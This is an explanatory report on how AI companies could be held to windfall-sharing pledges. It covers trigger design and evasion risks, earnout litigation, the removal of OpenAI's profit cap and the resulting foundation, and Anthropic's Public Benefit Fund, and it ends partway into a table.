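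The company can also take on the obligation in several countries. The parent and its main subsidiaries could each promise to pay the full amount, so that the distributor could pursue whichever had money it could collect. If they agreed to settle disputes by arbitration, an award made in one country would be enforceable in the more than 170 countries that have joined the New York Convention, a treaty on arbitration. O'Keefe and colleagues would also spread the recipients across several countries and cut off any that a government took over. The contract would have to suit each legal system. A charitable pledge that binds a company in New York might not bind it in London because, as Bridge notes, English law doesn't let anyone sue on a promise merely because they relied on it.

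Argentina's dispute with its creditors shows that a court can put pressure on a debtor it can't force to pay. After the country defaulted in 2001, some bondholders refused to accept reduced payments and sued in New York. Argentina ignored the judgments for years. Then a judge barred it from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid the ones who had sued, and banks obeyed the order. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with the main holdouts in 2016, when a new government wanted to borrow abroad. A windfall contract could use the same method by forbidding the company to pay dividends until it has paid the distributor.

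Courts can enforce the promise only while the company needs banks, customers and suppliers that obey courts. A company earning trillions of dollars from sales would need all of them, and would want courts to enforce its own contracts. So an early sale of the AI to a company that never signed probably threatens the promise more than open defiance of a judge would.

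## Choosing the trigger and the form of payment

A company can keep to its contract and still pay nothing if its reported profit stays below the trigger. Suppose it has promised 20% of any annual profit above $500 billion. If it earns $1 trillion but reports only $500 billion, at no loss to its shareholders, it avoids paying $100 billion.

### What to measure

Profit is an obvious trigger because a profitable company can usually afford to pay. But managers have a lot of control over reported profit. Companies generally deduct research spending from profit immediately, so one that was heading for $1 trillion could spend an extra $500 billion on research and report half as much. Its shareholders would own whatever the research produced. Amazon lost $241 million in 2014 on sales of $89 billion, and investors still valued it at more than $140 billion. Not all such spending is evasion, and O'Keefe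 and colleagues want signatories to be able to reinvest prudently without a penalty, but they left the accounting rules for later work.

Managers can also move profit to another company. The Windfall Clause counts subsidiaries' profits, but that doesn't cover every case, because the parent's accounts don't include the full profits of businesses it doesn't control. Suppose the parent puts its AI into a new company, keeps 40% of the shares and gives the other 60% to its own shareholders, so the same people still own all of it. If the new company earns $1 trillion, the parent reports only its 40% share, or $400 billion, and owes nothing.

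The parent could get the same result by licensing its technology cheaply to a company with the same owners. A contract could prevent both by counting the profits of any business that uses the signatory's technology and shares most of its owners. Deciding what to count would be harder when outsiders own much of the business. In May 2026, OpenAI launched a consulting arm with outside investors, valued at $14 billion, according to an Axios report cited in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for such arrangements, so a contract can't simply forbid them.

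Revenue is harder to hide than profit, and spending more on research doesn't reduce it. But a company with $2 trillion in sales and $2 trillion in costs would owe a payment with no profit to cover it. A signatory could also stay below a revenue trigger by licensing its technology cheaply to a new company. If it charges $10 billion for technology that brings the new company $2 trillion from customers, it records only the $10 billion as revenue.

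O'Keefe and colleagues find the company's market value especially promising as a trigger, because managers who push it down will upset shareholders. But managers can reduce it without harming shareholders. A company worth $11 trillion could borrow $2 trillion to buy back shares. The remaining shares would be worth about $9 trillion, and shareholders would have the other $2 trillion in cash. The contract could deal with this by counting dividends and buybacks since signing as part of the company's value. An unlisted company has no daily share price, so its contract would also need an independent valuer.

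Share prices can rise on hope alone, so a company might owe money before it had made any profit. Averaging the price over a year would reduce the effect of a short bubble, and paying in shares would spare the company the need to find cash.

Dividends are the easiest measure to keep low, since a company can choose not to pay any. Google and its parent, Alphabet, paid none until 2024. A trigger based on everything investors receive from the company, like OpenAI's original cap on investor returns, would also count buybacks. But the company could still avoid the trigger by keeping the windfall and reinvesting it.

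### How targets fail in practice

Buyers and sellers of companies have long used payments that depend on a target. When they disagree about what a business is worth, the buyer may pay part of the price at once and promise the rest, called an earnout, if the business does well. SRS Acquiom's *2026 M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) reports that, outside life sciences, sellers received something in 59% of deals with earnouts, but only 21% of the maximum amount across all those deals. These figures don't measure how often buyers avoided paying what they owed, because sellers may also have agreed to targets that were too optimistic.

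Johnson & Johnson bought the surgical-robot company Auris in 2019 for $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products reached ten milestones. It paid none of the extra money. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* that one milestone required a particular type of regulatory approval, and the regulator later asked for a different type. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to treat the two as equivalent because the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it.

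The sellers still won most of their case. Johnson & Johnson had promised to put as much effort into the robot as it normally put into its own priority devices, so the court could compare the two. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers. A windfall contract could likewise set a benchmark for how the company must run the AI business. It could also name a replacement in case the IMF stops publishing its figure for world product.

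The sellers of Cyveillance had a weaker contract. The buyer, Qinetiq, paid $40 million and promised an earnout of up to $40 million more if revenue reached certain targets. It agreed not to divert or delay revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting" the earnout. Revenue fell short and the sellers sued, but they couldn't prove intent. The courts refused to add a broader duty of good faith, partly because the sellers had asked for stronger promises during the negotiations and the buyer had rejected them (Healy and Cogen 2015, *Lazard v. Qinetiq*). Delaware's implied duty of good faith stops a buyer from purposely interfering with an earnout but doesn't by itself require the buyer to help the sellers earn it (CMM LLP, *Earnout Payments and the Implied Covenant of Good Faith*). A windfall contract should therefore list actions the company may not take, whatever its reasons.

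A single deadline is also risky. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene for $80.3 billion, Celgene's shareholders received rights to a further payment if regulators approved certain drugs in time. One approval came 36 days late, BioPharma Dive reports, and the rights expired without payment. The holders' trustee claimed that Bristol Myers had not made "diligent efforts" to meet the deadline. If the contract had reduced the payment a little for each day of delay, the late approval would have saved the company much less.

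### Shares, warrants and cash compared

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion today and in ten years will be worth either the same or $20 trillion. Its annual profit will be $20 billion in the first case and $1 trillion in the second. If investors want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends in the meantime, today's price implies that they put the chance of growth at about 8%.

The company could give a distributor 5% of its shares now, or promise it 20% of annual profit above $500 billion. Or it could give the distributor a warrant to buy new shares, equal to 10% of the existing ones, at a price that values the company at $10 trillion.

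| Form | If the company stays at $1 trillion | If it grows to $20 trillion | Approximate cost to shareholders today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shares | $50 billion | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| Warrant on 10% | Nothing | About $909 billion | $29 billion |
| 20% of profit above $500 billion | Nothing | $100 billion a year, worth about $2 trillion | $65 billion |

If the company is worth $20 trillion, the warrant lets the distributor pay $1 trillion for shares worth $2 trillion, a gain of $1 trillion. Issuing those shares below their market value makes every share worth less, which reduces the gain to about $909 billion. The contract can let the distributor take this gain in shares, about 4.5% of the company, so that it doesn't need to raise $1 trillion in cash.

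The cash promise is the most expensive if investors value the payments as they value profits, at 20 times the yearly amount. They might use a somewhat lower multiple, because the payments are less steady than profits. If profit fell by a quarter, to $750 billion, the payment would halve. Pledging 10% instead of 20% would make the cash promise cost about as much as the warrant.

The 5% stake costs existing investors money even if the company never grows. That possibility accounts for about $18 billion of the stake's $50 billion cost, which the warrant and the cash promise avoid. But the stake is the simplest of the three for new investors, because the price they pay for their shares already reflects the gift. If the company sells new shares equal to 10% of the existing ones, the distributor's stake falls from 5% to about 4.5%, the same proportional drop as for any other existing shareholder.

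A buyer of new shares would pay slightly less if a warrant were outstanding, because shareholders would give up about 4.5% of the company if it succeeded. The cash promise is a bigger obstacle to raising money, since it also takes part of what the new money earns. If a company already above the trigger raises another $1 trillion and earns $100 billion a year on it, $20 billion of that goes to the distributor.

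The cash promise also gives managers a new reason to evade it every year. Each dollar of profit above the trigger that they move elsewhere saves the company 20 cents, and shareholders still own the dollar. A warrant gives them little reason to destroy value, because when the company is worth $20 trillion, each dollar of lost value costs the other shareholders about 91 cents. Those shareholders gain only by taking value out for themselves. For example, a company worth $12 trillion could pay them $3 trillion in dividends, reducing its value to $9 trillion and leaving the warrant not worth using. Warrants often guard against this by lowering the purchase price after an unusually large dividend.

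The company might also sell itself before the warrant is worth using. If the company is worth $8 trillion and a larger one buys it for $9 trillion in shares, a warrant that ends with the sale pays nothing. But the old shareholders now own part of the buyer, so they still gain if the AI business later becomes worth $20 trillion.

A distributor that already owns shares doesn't depend on a trigger, but other shareholders could still reduce what its shares are worth. Suppose the company gives them new preferred shares with a right to the first $10 trillion of the company's value. If the company is worth $20 trillion, only $10 trillion is left for the ordinary shares, and the distributor's 5% is worth $500 billion instead of $1 trillion. The distributor needs a contract that forbids the company from issuing such shares unless it sells them at a fair price or offers them to every shareholder equally.

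Another advantage of giving shares early is that companies would have time to get used to the arrangement before a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point about a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies. They contrast it with a profit-based clause, which companies might resist more strongly as a windfall approached.

### Stock options and convertible bonds

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed giving the distributor stock options or contingent convertible bonds, to keep investors from moving to rivals that hadn't signed. Stock options work like the warrant in the example. Contingent convertible bonds turn into shares if a specified event happens. Banks sell bonds that convert when the bank is in trouble, but the distributor's would convert only if the company earned windfall profits. The distributor would then own part of the company, leaving the other shareholders with a smaller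 fraction of its future profits.

They argued that the company could still attract new investors by selling them preferred shares with a stronger claim to the windfall than the distributor's. A former equity analyst replied that this wouldn't solve the problem, because investors lose the same amount whether the company pays in cash or in shares. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of shares, and one that has to hand over $1 billion of shares can buy the same amount back.

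The analyst argued that priority wouldn't help much either, because it matters mainly when a company is bankrupt, and a bankrupt company owes nothing under a windfall clause. Investors worry about what they will have to give up if the company succeeds.

The company could instead exempt all shares it sold after signing. The analyst accepted that this would mostly solve the fundraising problem, but pointed out that it would also let the company escape the pledge. If it had 100 shares when it signed and later issued 900 more, a 20% pledge would apply to a tenth of its profit, so the distributor would get 2% of the total. The company could then buy back the original 100 shares and owe nothing.

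One of the proposal's authors replied that later feedback had favoured a different design, in which the company would issue very junior shares at signing, while they were worth little, and a trust would hold them. The shares could, for example, carry a right to 10% of any value above $10 trillion, which would be worth $1 trillion if the company reached $20 trillion. The trust would already own the shares when the windfall arrived, so the company couldn't refuse to issue them. Investors would still give up whatever the distributor receives, so this design doesn't answer the analyst's main objection.

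O'Keefe and colleagues recommend nonvoting shares. If the conversion could give the distributor control, a Delaware board might have to seek the best available price for that control, which makes little sense for a gift. But a distributor without votes can't block a harmful decision at a shareholder meeting, so it has to rely on its contract.

### Leaving the company less to decide later

Contracts can also take some of the later decisions away from the company. The table lists six ways to do this.

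| Device | What it prevents | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring shares at signing | A refusal to hand them over after the windfall | Their full value, even if no windfall comes |
| Escrow | A refusal to issue shares once the company reaches the trigger | Possible dilution, which new investors will take into account |
| Independent trustees | A friendly distributor that cancels the debt or never sues | Influence over who enforces the promise |
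| Outside audits | Hidden or relocated profits | Fees, and access to confidential accounts |
| Terms that bind a successor | Escape through a sale, merger or licence | Fewer buyers and a lower price |
| Amendment only with outsiders' consent | Weaker terms just before payment | The freedom to correct a bad formula alone |

In an escrow, a neutral agent holds the shares and releases them when the company reaches the trigger. In the example, the agent could hold 5% of the shares and release them to the distributor once the company's value has averaged more than $10 trillion for a year. If that didn't happen within 20 years, the company would get them back. An escrow that expired after ten years would cost shareholders about $32 billion today, compared with $50 billion for an outright gift. But the distributor would go from owning nothing to owning $500 billion of shares when the company reached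 the trigger, so managers would have a strong reason to keep the company just below it. The agent could instead release 1% at $12 trillion and another 1% for each further $2 trillion.

Trustees are useful only if the contract makes clear who appoints them. Claims Journal (2024) reports that a federal judge dismissed a $6.4 billion suit over the Celgene rights because the holders hadn't properly appointed UMB Bank as their trustee. A majority of the beneficial owners, who were entitled to the money, supported the bank, but it needed a majority of the registered owners. The dismissal came after three years of litigation, and the judge didn't decide whether Bristol Myers had delayed the drugs. In December 2025, the same judge allowed UMB to pursue a claim that Bristol Myers had acted in bad faith by removing the rights from a stock exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face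 $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025).

Anthropic already uses special shares to give outsiders power, though not to enforce a payment. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold shares that let them elect directors, at first one of five and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). A windfall distributor's trustees would need less control, only the rights to see the company's accounts, sue it and veto changes to the promise.

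A company's ordinary auditors check whether its accounts follow the rules, and the accounts may do so even if the company has moved the profit elsewhere. The distributor's auditor would also need to see contracts with affiliates, including the prices they pay for the technology. The company could limit the risk to its secrets by letting the auditor report only the amount due and any suspected breach. If the two sides disagreed, an independent expert could set the figure within, say, 60 days, and the company would pay the undisputed part in the meantime.

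A successor term could bar the company from selling or licensing its main AI technology unless the buyer took on the promise. For a warrant, the contract could replace the shares it covers with an equivalent number of the buyer's shares, or require the buyer to pay what the warrant was worth on the day of the sale. The warrant would have value even if the company sold for $9 trillion, because the company might still have grown past $10 trillion, and without a payment the buyer would get that chance for free.

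If amendments require outsiders' consent, a board can't rewrite the promise on its own, but it can still use any discretion the promise already gives it. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), for instance, the board decides whether to add shares to the company's fund as the company grows. To remove that choice, a contract has to say that the company "will" transfer the shares, state how many and when, and give an outsider the right to demand them.

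## How OpenAI's profit cap was written and removed

In 2019, OpenAI promised a charity all investor returns above a set limit. On paper, this was far more generous than the Windfall Clause. OpenAI dropped the limit in 2025, while it was still spending much more than it earned. The promise had a clear trigger and a named recipient, and investors had agreed to it. But the same board ran the charity and controlled the company, so there was no independent recipient to refuse worse terms.

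### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can) benefits all of humanity. By 2019, it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Microsoft and other backers would not donate that much and wanted a financial return (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI therefore created a "capped-profit" partnership, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees a stake.

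Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit owned everything above that. OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100 for its first round of investors. It negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to set lower caps for later investors because they would take less risk. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019).

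Suppose a first-round investor put in $10 million. As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, the cap would matter only after the investment had returned $1 billion. If it returned $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it returned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. The pledged share τ was zero below the cap and 100% above it, as in Bostrom's original clause. A later investor who put in the same amount, with returns capped at seven times the investment, would keep $70 million of the $5 billion.

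The nonprofit's board also controlled the partnership, and investors had no vote on how to run it. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission first, even if doing so cost them their whole stake.

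However, OpenAI left itself some room to change the cap. Its announcement said the company was "legally and personally" committed to the mission but might "update our implementation as the world changes", and the cap was part of that implementation.

### A cap that could outgrow the windfall

At first, the caps for new investors fell, which favoured the nonprofit. Sam Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 fit that description, with a target return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

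In 2023, The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the change, and it is not clear whether it applied to every investor.

At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times by 2035 and 1,540 times by 2040. By 2040, the investor who put in $10 million could keep $15.4 billion instead of $1 billion. An investment still below its cap in 2025 would have to grow by more than 20% a year to reach it. The Windfall Clause's threshold also rises over time, but only as fast as the world economy. If the report was right, OpenAI had given up much of the promise two years before it announced the end of the cap.

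### Why investors wanted the structure changed

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2024) reports that the company's unusual structure was making it harder to raise money.

Investors in OpenAI's previous two funding rounds could reportedly demand $26.6 billion back, plus interest, if it did not end the nonprofit's control by a deadline, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. The Japanese investor SoftBank made a further $22.5 billion conditional on OpenAI completing a restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

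OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had refused to invest because of the nonprofit's role. The economist Luigi Zingales replied that a cap of 100 times the original investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money. He has a point about the first round, but later investors had much lower caps. They also bought in when the company was already worth far more, so their investments had less room to grow.

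When OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that it would drop its profit caps, Altman said they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful ones. But if rivals share the market, OpenAI is less likely to reach the caps, so keeping them would cost investors less. A stronger argument is that OpenAI has to compete with those rivals for capital, and investors can buy uncapped shares in them. Journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, infers from the effort to remove the caps that investors saw a real possibility of OpenAI doing extremely well, since the caps would affect them only in that case.

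### What each opponent achieved

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the clearest right to object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review in October 2024. Rob Bonta of California soon asked how OpenAI planned to move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

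A group of charities petitioned Bonta to act, and former employees wrote the open letter described earlier. OpenAI (2025) responded to the petition by telling Bonta that it was meeting all its legal obligations. Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, tried to buy it for $97.4 billion in early 2025. A judge refused his request to halt the conversion but let other parts of the suit go ahead (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

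Jennings's office says OpenAI decided in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. Musk's lawyer called the new plan a "transparent dodge" because private investors would still gain from charitable assets. Lovely thinks the announcement helped OpenAI because the press and public treated it as a victory for opponents of the restructuring, even though OpenAI was removing the profit cap.

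The negotiations then turned to what the nonprofit should get in return. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. That September, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion.

| Who applied pressure | What they gained | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Investors, including Microsoft | Ordinary shares with no cap | An end to the nonprofit's formal control |
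| Charities and former staff | Continued nonprofit control, which the states also wanted | The cap on investors' returns |
| Musk | A trial, and possibly a better price for the nonprofit | An order to stop the restructuring |
| The attorneys general | Nonprofit control, safety powers and a large stake | The cap, or any minimum for the stake or grants |

Musk's bid may have raised the price, because the states could hardly let the nonprofit accept much less than an outsider had offered. This is only a guess, since OpenAI's value was rising quickly anyway.

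The attorneys general could have gone to court to keep the cap, but they would have risked a long fight with one of California's most important companies. OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if they didn't get their way, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lovely cites. Altman later said he had assured Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave.

### The terms of October 2025

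The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Microsoft's share as roughly 27%, with the other 47% held by current and former employees and other investors. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Fortune (2025).

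The foundation also has a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The number of shares increases the further the price is above that target. OpenAI has not published the number of shares or the full formula. The Information, cited by Lovely, reported that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion.

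The target depends on OpenAI's share price rather than its total value. In October 2025, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise in the share price would make it worth $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. If it doubled the number of shares by 2040, it would have to be worth more than $10 trillion before the warrant paid anything. The payout also depends on the share price when the warrant expires, so a market crash in the autumn of 2040 could cost the foundation an enormous sum, even if the price had been far above the target for years.

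The foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also let it remove them. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or issue more Class N shares. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

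The company must also give the foundation free access to the models, research and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This access could become very valuable if AI does most of the world's work, though the agreement doesn't specify how much computing power the foundation may use.

The agreement is much firmer than the 2019 announcement because California can enforce it in a San Francisco court and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent. But it doesn't stop the foundation from giving up its Class N shares. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a sale of the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The agreement doesn't let the attorney general veto these changes, so the state would have to find grounds to challenge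 them in court.

Critics doubt that the foundation will use its power. Seven of its eight directors initially sat on the company's board as well, not counting one who has since left. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, argues that this overlap undermines the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors, because the foundation's directors would be dismissing themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", since the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Todor Markov, another former employee, is more hopeful because the foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which gives the attorneys general a continuing way to intervene.

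The agreement required a second foundation director to leave the company's board within a year. Even then, most of the people who decide whether the company treats the foundation fairly will also be running the company.

### What the foundation gave up

Whether the foundation gained or lost from the deal depends on how much OpenAI will eventually be worth. Suppose that:

- investors and employees could together have received $1 trillion before reaching their caps, with nothing for the nonprofit until then
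- OpenAI's value equals everything it will ever pay to its owners
- the foundation keeps its 26%, and the warrant pays nothing.

The $1 trillion is a guess, because OpenAI never published a total. The table also shows that the total would have reached $15.4 trillion if every cap had grown by 20% a year from 2025 to 2040.

| OpenAI's eventual value | Old terms, fixed caps | Old terms, growing caps | New terms |
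|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | Nothing | $1.3 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29 trillion | $14.6 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

The last row is close to Lovely's estimate of $30.9 trillion, which is based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about the value of AGI.

With fixed caps, the foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion. If the caps had totalled $500 billion, the threshold would be about $680 billion, below the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026. With growing caps, it would be almost $21 trillion. Any claim about how much the public lost in 2025 therefore depends heavily on the reported 20% rule.

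The warrant narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it. If it let the foundation buy new shares equal to 10% of the existing ones at ten times their October 2025 price, it would add about $1.7 trillion in the $30 trillion case, bringing the foundation's total to $9.5 trillion. To get as much as it would have under the old terms with fixed caps, the foundation would need to own about 97% of the company.

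### Shares now or trillions later

OpenAI argues that the foundation is better off with money it can use soon. Taylor (2025) writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that it has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". A claim that pays only after investors have reached their profit caps can't fund safety research or help people who lose their jobs before then. The foundation can also sell shares or borrow against them, which would have been much harder with a claim on profits above the caps.

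The new terms are also safer for the foundation. Suppose OpenAI will be worth either $1 trillion or $30 trillion. The foundation gets at least $260 billion under the new terms, but might get nothing under the old ones. On average, though, the old terms are worth more if the chance of the $30 trillion outcome is above about 1.2% with fixed caps, or about 3.7% with growing caps. The warrant in the example would raise these thresholds only to 1.3% and 4.8%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely to be worth tens of trillions of dollars to its developer should therefore prefer the old terms, unless money is much more useful before AGI than afterwards.

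The restructuring might also have made success more likely by helping OpenAI raise capital. In the $30 trillion case, however, the foundation's 26% would be worth only a little over a quarter of what it would have received under fixed caps. To make up the difference, the restructuring would have to make that outcome almost four times as likely.

OpenAI's strongest argument may be that the old promise was weak, though the company can't comfortably say so. Its board could change the caps and had reportedly done so already. A claim to $29 trillion is worth much less if the company can negotiate it away before paying, whereas the foundation already owns its shares.

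Zvi Mowshowitz has called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He argues that control of OpenAI was by itself worth 20% to 40% of the company, so the foundation's 26% stake compensates it little or not at all for the profits above the caps. This argument is weaker if the foundation has really kept control, because it doesn't need to be paid for something it still has. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, says OpenAI "may be one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history" because it gave private investors so much that had belonged to the public.

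The legal experts Lovely interviewed said the states should have required OpenAI to show that the change would advance the mission before allowing it. Jennings's statement says the deal will help the nonprofit "sustain its mission far into the future", but it doesn't compare the old claim with the new stake. Without that comparison, the public can't tell whether the attorneys general thought the extreme outcome was too unlikely to matter or decided it wasn't worth a fight.

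### A rich foundation that has spent little

At the end of 2025, the foundation held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year.

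The nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its business, and its grants in 2024 came to $7.6 million. In March 2026, the foundation promised to give much more, $1 billion over the next year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). It had already committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but it didn't say when it would spend that money, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

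In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million in grants for public health and biology data (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). In October, it announced $50 million for 163 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, 2026, *Supporting Communities*). *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the first eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars, but it is an AI-generated summary that doesn't name its source for these figures.

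Even $1 billion is 0.6% of the $167 billion the foundation held at the end of 2025. American law requires a typical private foundation to distribute at least 5% of its endowment a year (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*), which here would be about $8.4 billion. The agreement with California sets no minimum distribution. The foundation can fairly reply that it was building a staff almost from nothing and that shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell.

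The foundation's percentage of OpenAI has probably fallen since the restructuring. In May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers valued the foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, or about 23% of the company's $852 billion valuation. Dilution hasn't made the foundation poorer so far, because the company's value has risen much faster than the number of shares. But nothing in the agreement stops the percentage from falling further. If it fell to 15%, the foundation's share of a $30 trillion company would be $4.5 trillion, instead of $7.8 trillion at 26%.

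The lawyers cited the $200 billion in their defence against Musk and also argued that his donations had not been specific enough to create a charitable trust. The court dismissed his claims that month because he had sued too late, and Musk said he would appeal. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the appeal court will probably consider only a narrow legal question, such as when Musk should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Winning the appeal would probably revive the case but wouldn't restore the cap.

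OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share sale in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, Altman postponed the sale to 2027, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson (2026), *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A listing would probably dilute the foundation again, but it would also provide a public share price for tracking the warrant's value. Once the foundation could sell its shares on the open market, it would be harder for it to blame small grants on a lack of cash.

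## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, almost a year after OpenAI's restructuring, Anthropic announced its own plan to share with the public. It chose to put its shares in a company it owns, whereas OpenAI's shares went to a separate charity.

If stockholders approved the plan, Anthropic would put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board could then add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value "above a set baseline". The fund is a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business with few rules on how it spends its money. The only use Anthropic has ruled out is lobbying and political giving, in the United States or abroad. That rule covers the shares in the fund, so it doesn't stop Anthropic or its founders from spending other money on politics.

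Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public eight days later. The filing lists the fund's stake as 846.8 million Class N shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but carry no vote unless the law requires one. They generally become ordinary voting shares when an unrelated buyer or charity receives them.

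At the November sale price of $83 a share, the stake is worth about $70 billion. Anthropic said the fund might help, for example, workers who lose their jobs to AI. Divided equally, the whole stake would come to about $70,000 each for a million such workers, or $7,000 each for ten million.

It is less clear whether the fund has the shares yet. The announcement gave no date for the stockholder vote. Lichtenberg wrote that Anthropic "put" the shares into the fund, but almost a month later Pollard wrote that the company "plans to dedicate" them.

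### Where the 20% comes from

According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", before any increase in the fund. Most of these shares are not in the fund. The largest part comes from the seven co-founders, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each holds about 240 million shares, so their pledges total about 1.34 billion shares. The rest comes from employees' pledges and the company's matching donations.

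The table adds up the parts. The percentages are based on the roughly 17 billion shares implied by the filing, and the staff figures come from the earlier estimate.

| Source | Shares | Value at $83 each | Share of the company | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | 5% | Anthropic |
| Co-founders' pledges | About 1.34 billion | $112 billion | About 8% | Each co-founder |
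| Staff pledges and the company's match | About 800 million | $66 billion | About 5% | The employees |

The total is about 18%. Rounding may explain the difference from 20%, or the staff estimate may be too low.

Other shareholders pay for the fund and the match, while the co-founders' pledges come from their own wealth and can be revoked. The founders also won't lose much power by keeping their pledges, because most of their votes come from a separate share with no claim on profits. Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how to cast those votes.

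### A formula with several answers

The fund's stake can grow with the company, which makes it more like a windfall-sharing commitment than an ordinary gift of shares. How much it grows depends on what "every 50% increase" means.

On one reading, the steps compound: each comes at 1.5 times the previous one, so the first three are at 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline. On the other reading, each step adds half of the original baseline, so the first four are at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the baseline. Either way, the stake is 5% plus 2% for each step the company has passed, provided the board agrees every time.

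| Company's value | Stake if the steps compound | Stake if every step starts from the baseline | Stake if the board never adds shares |
|---|---|---|---|
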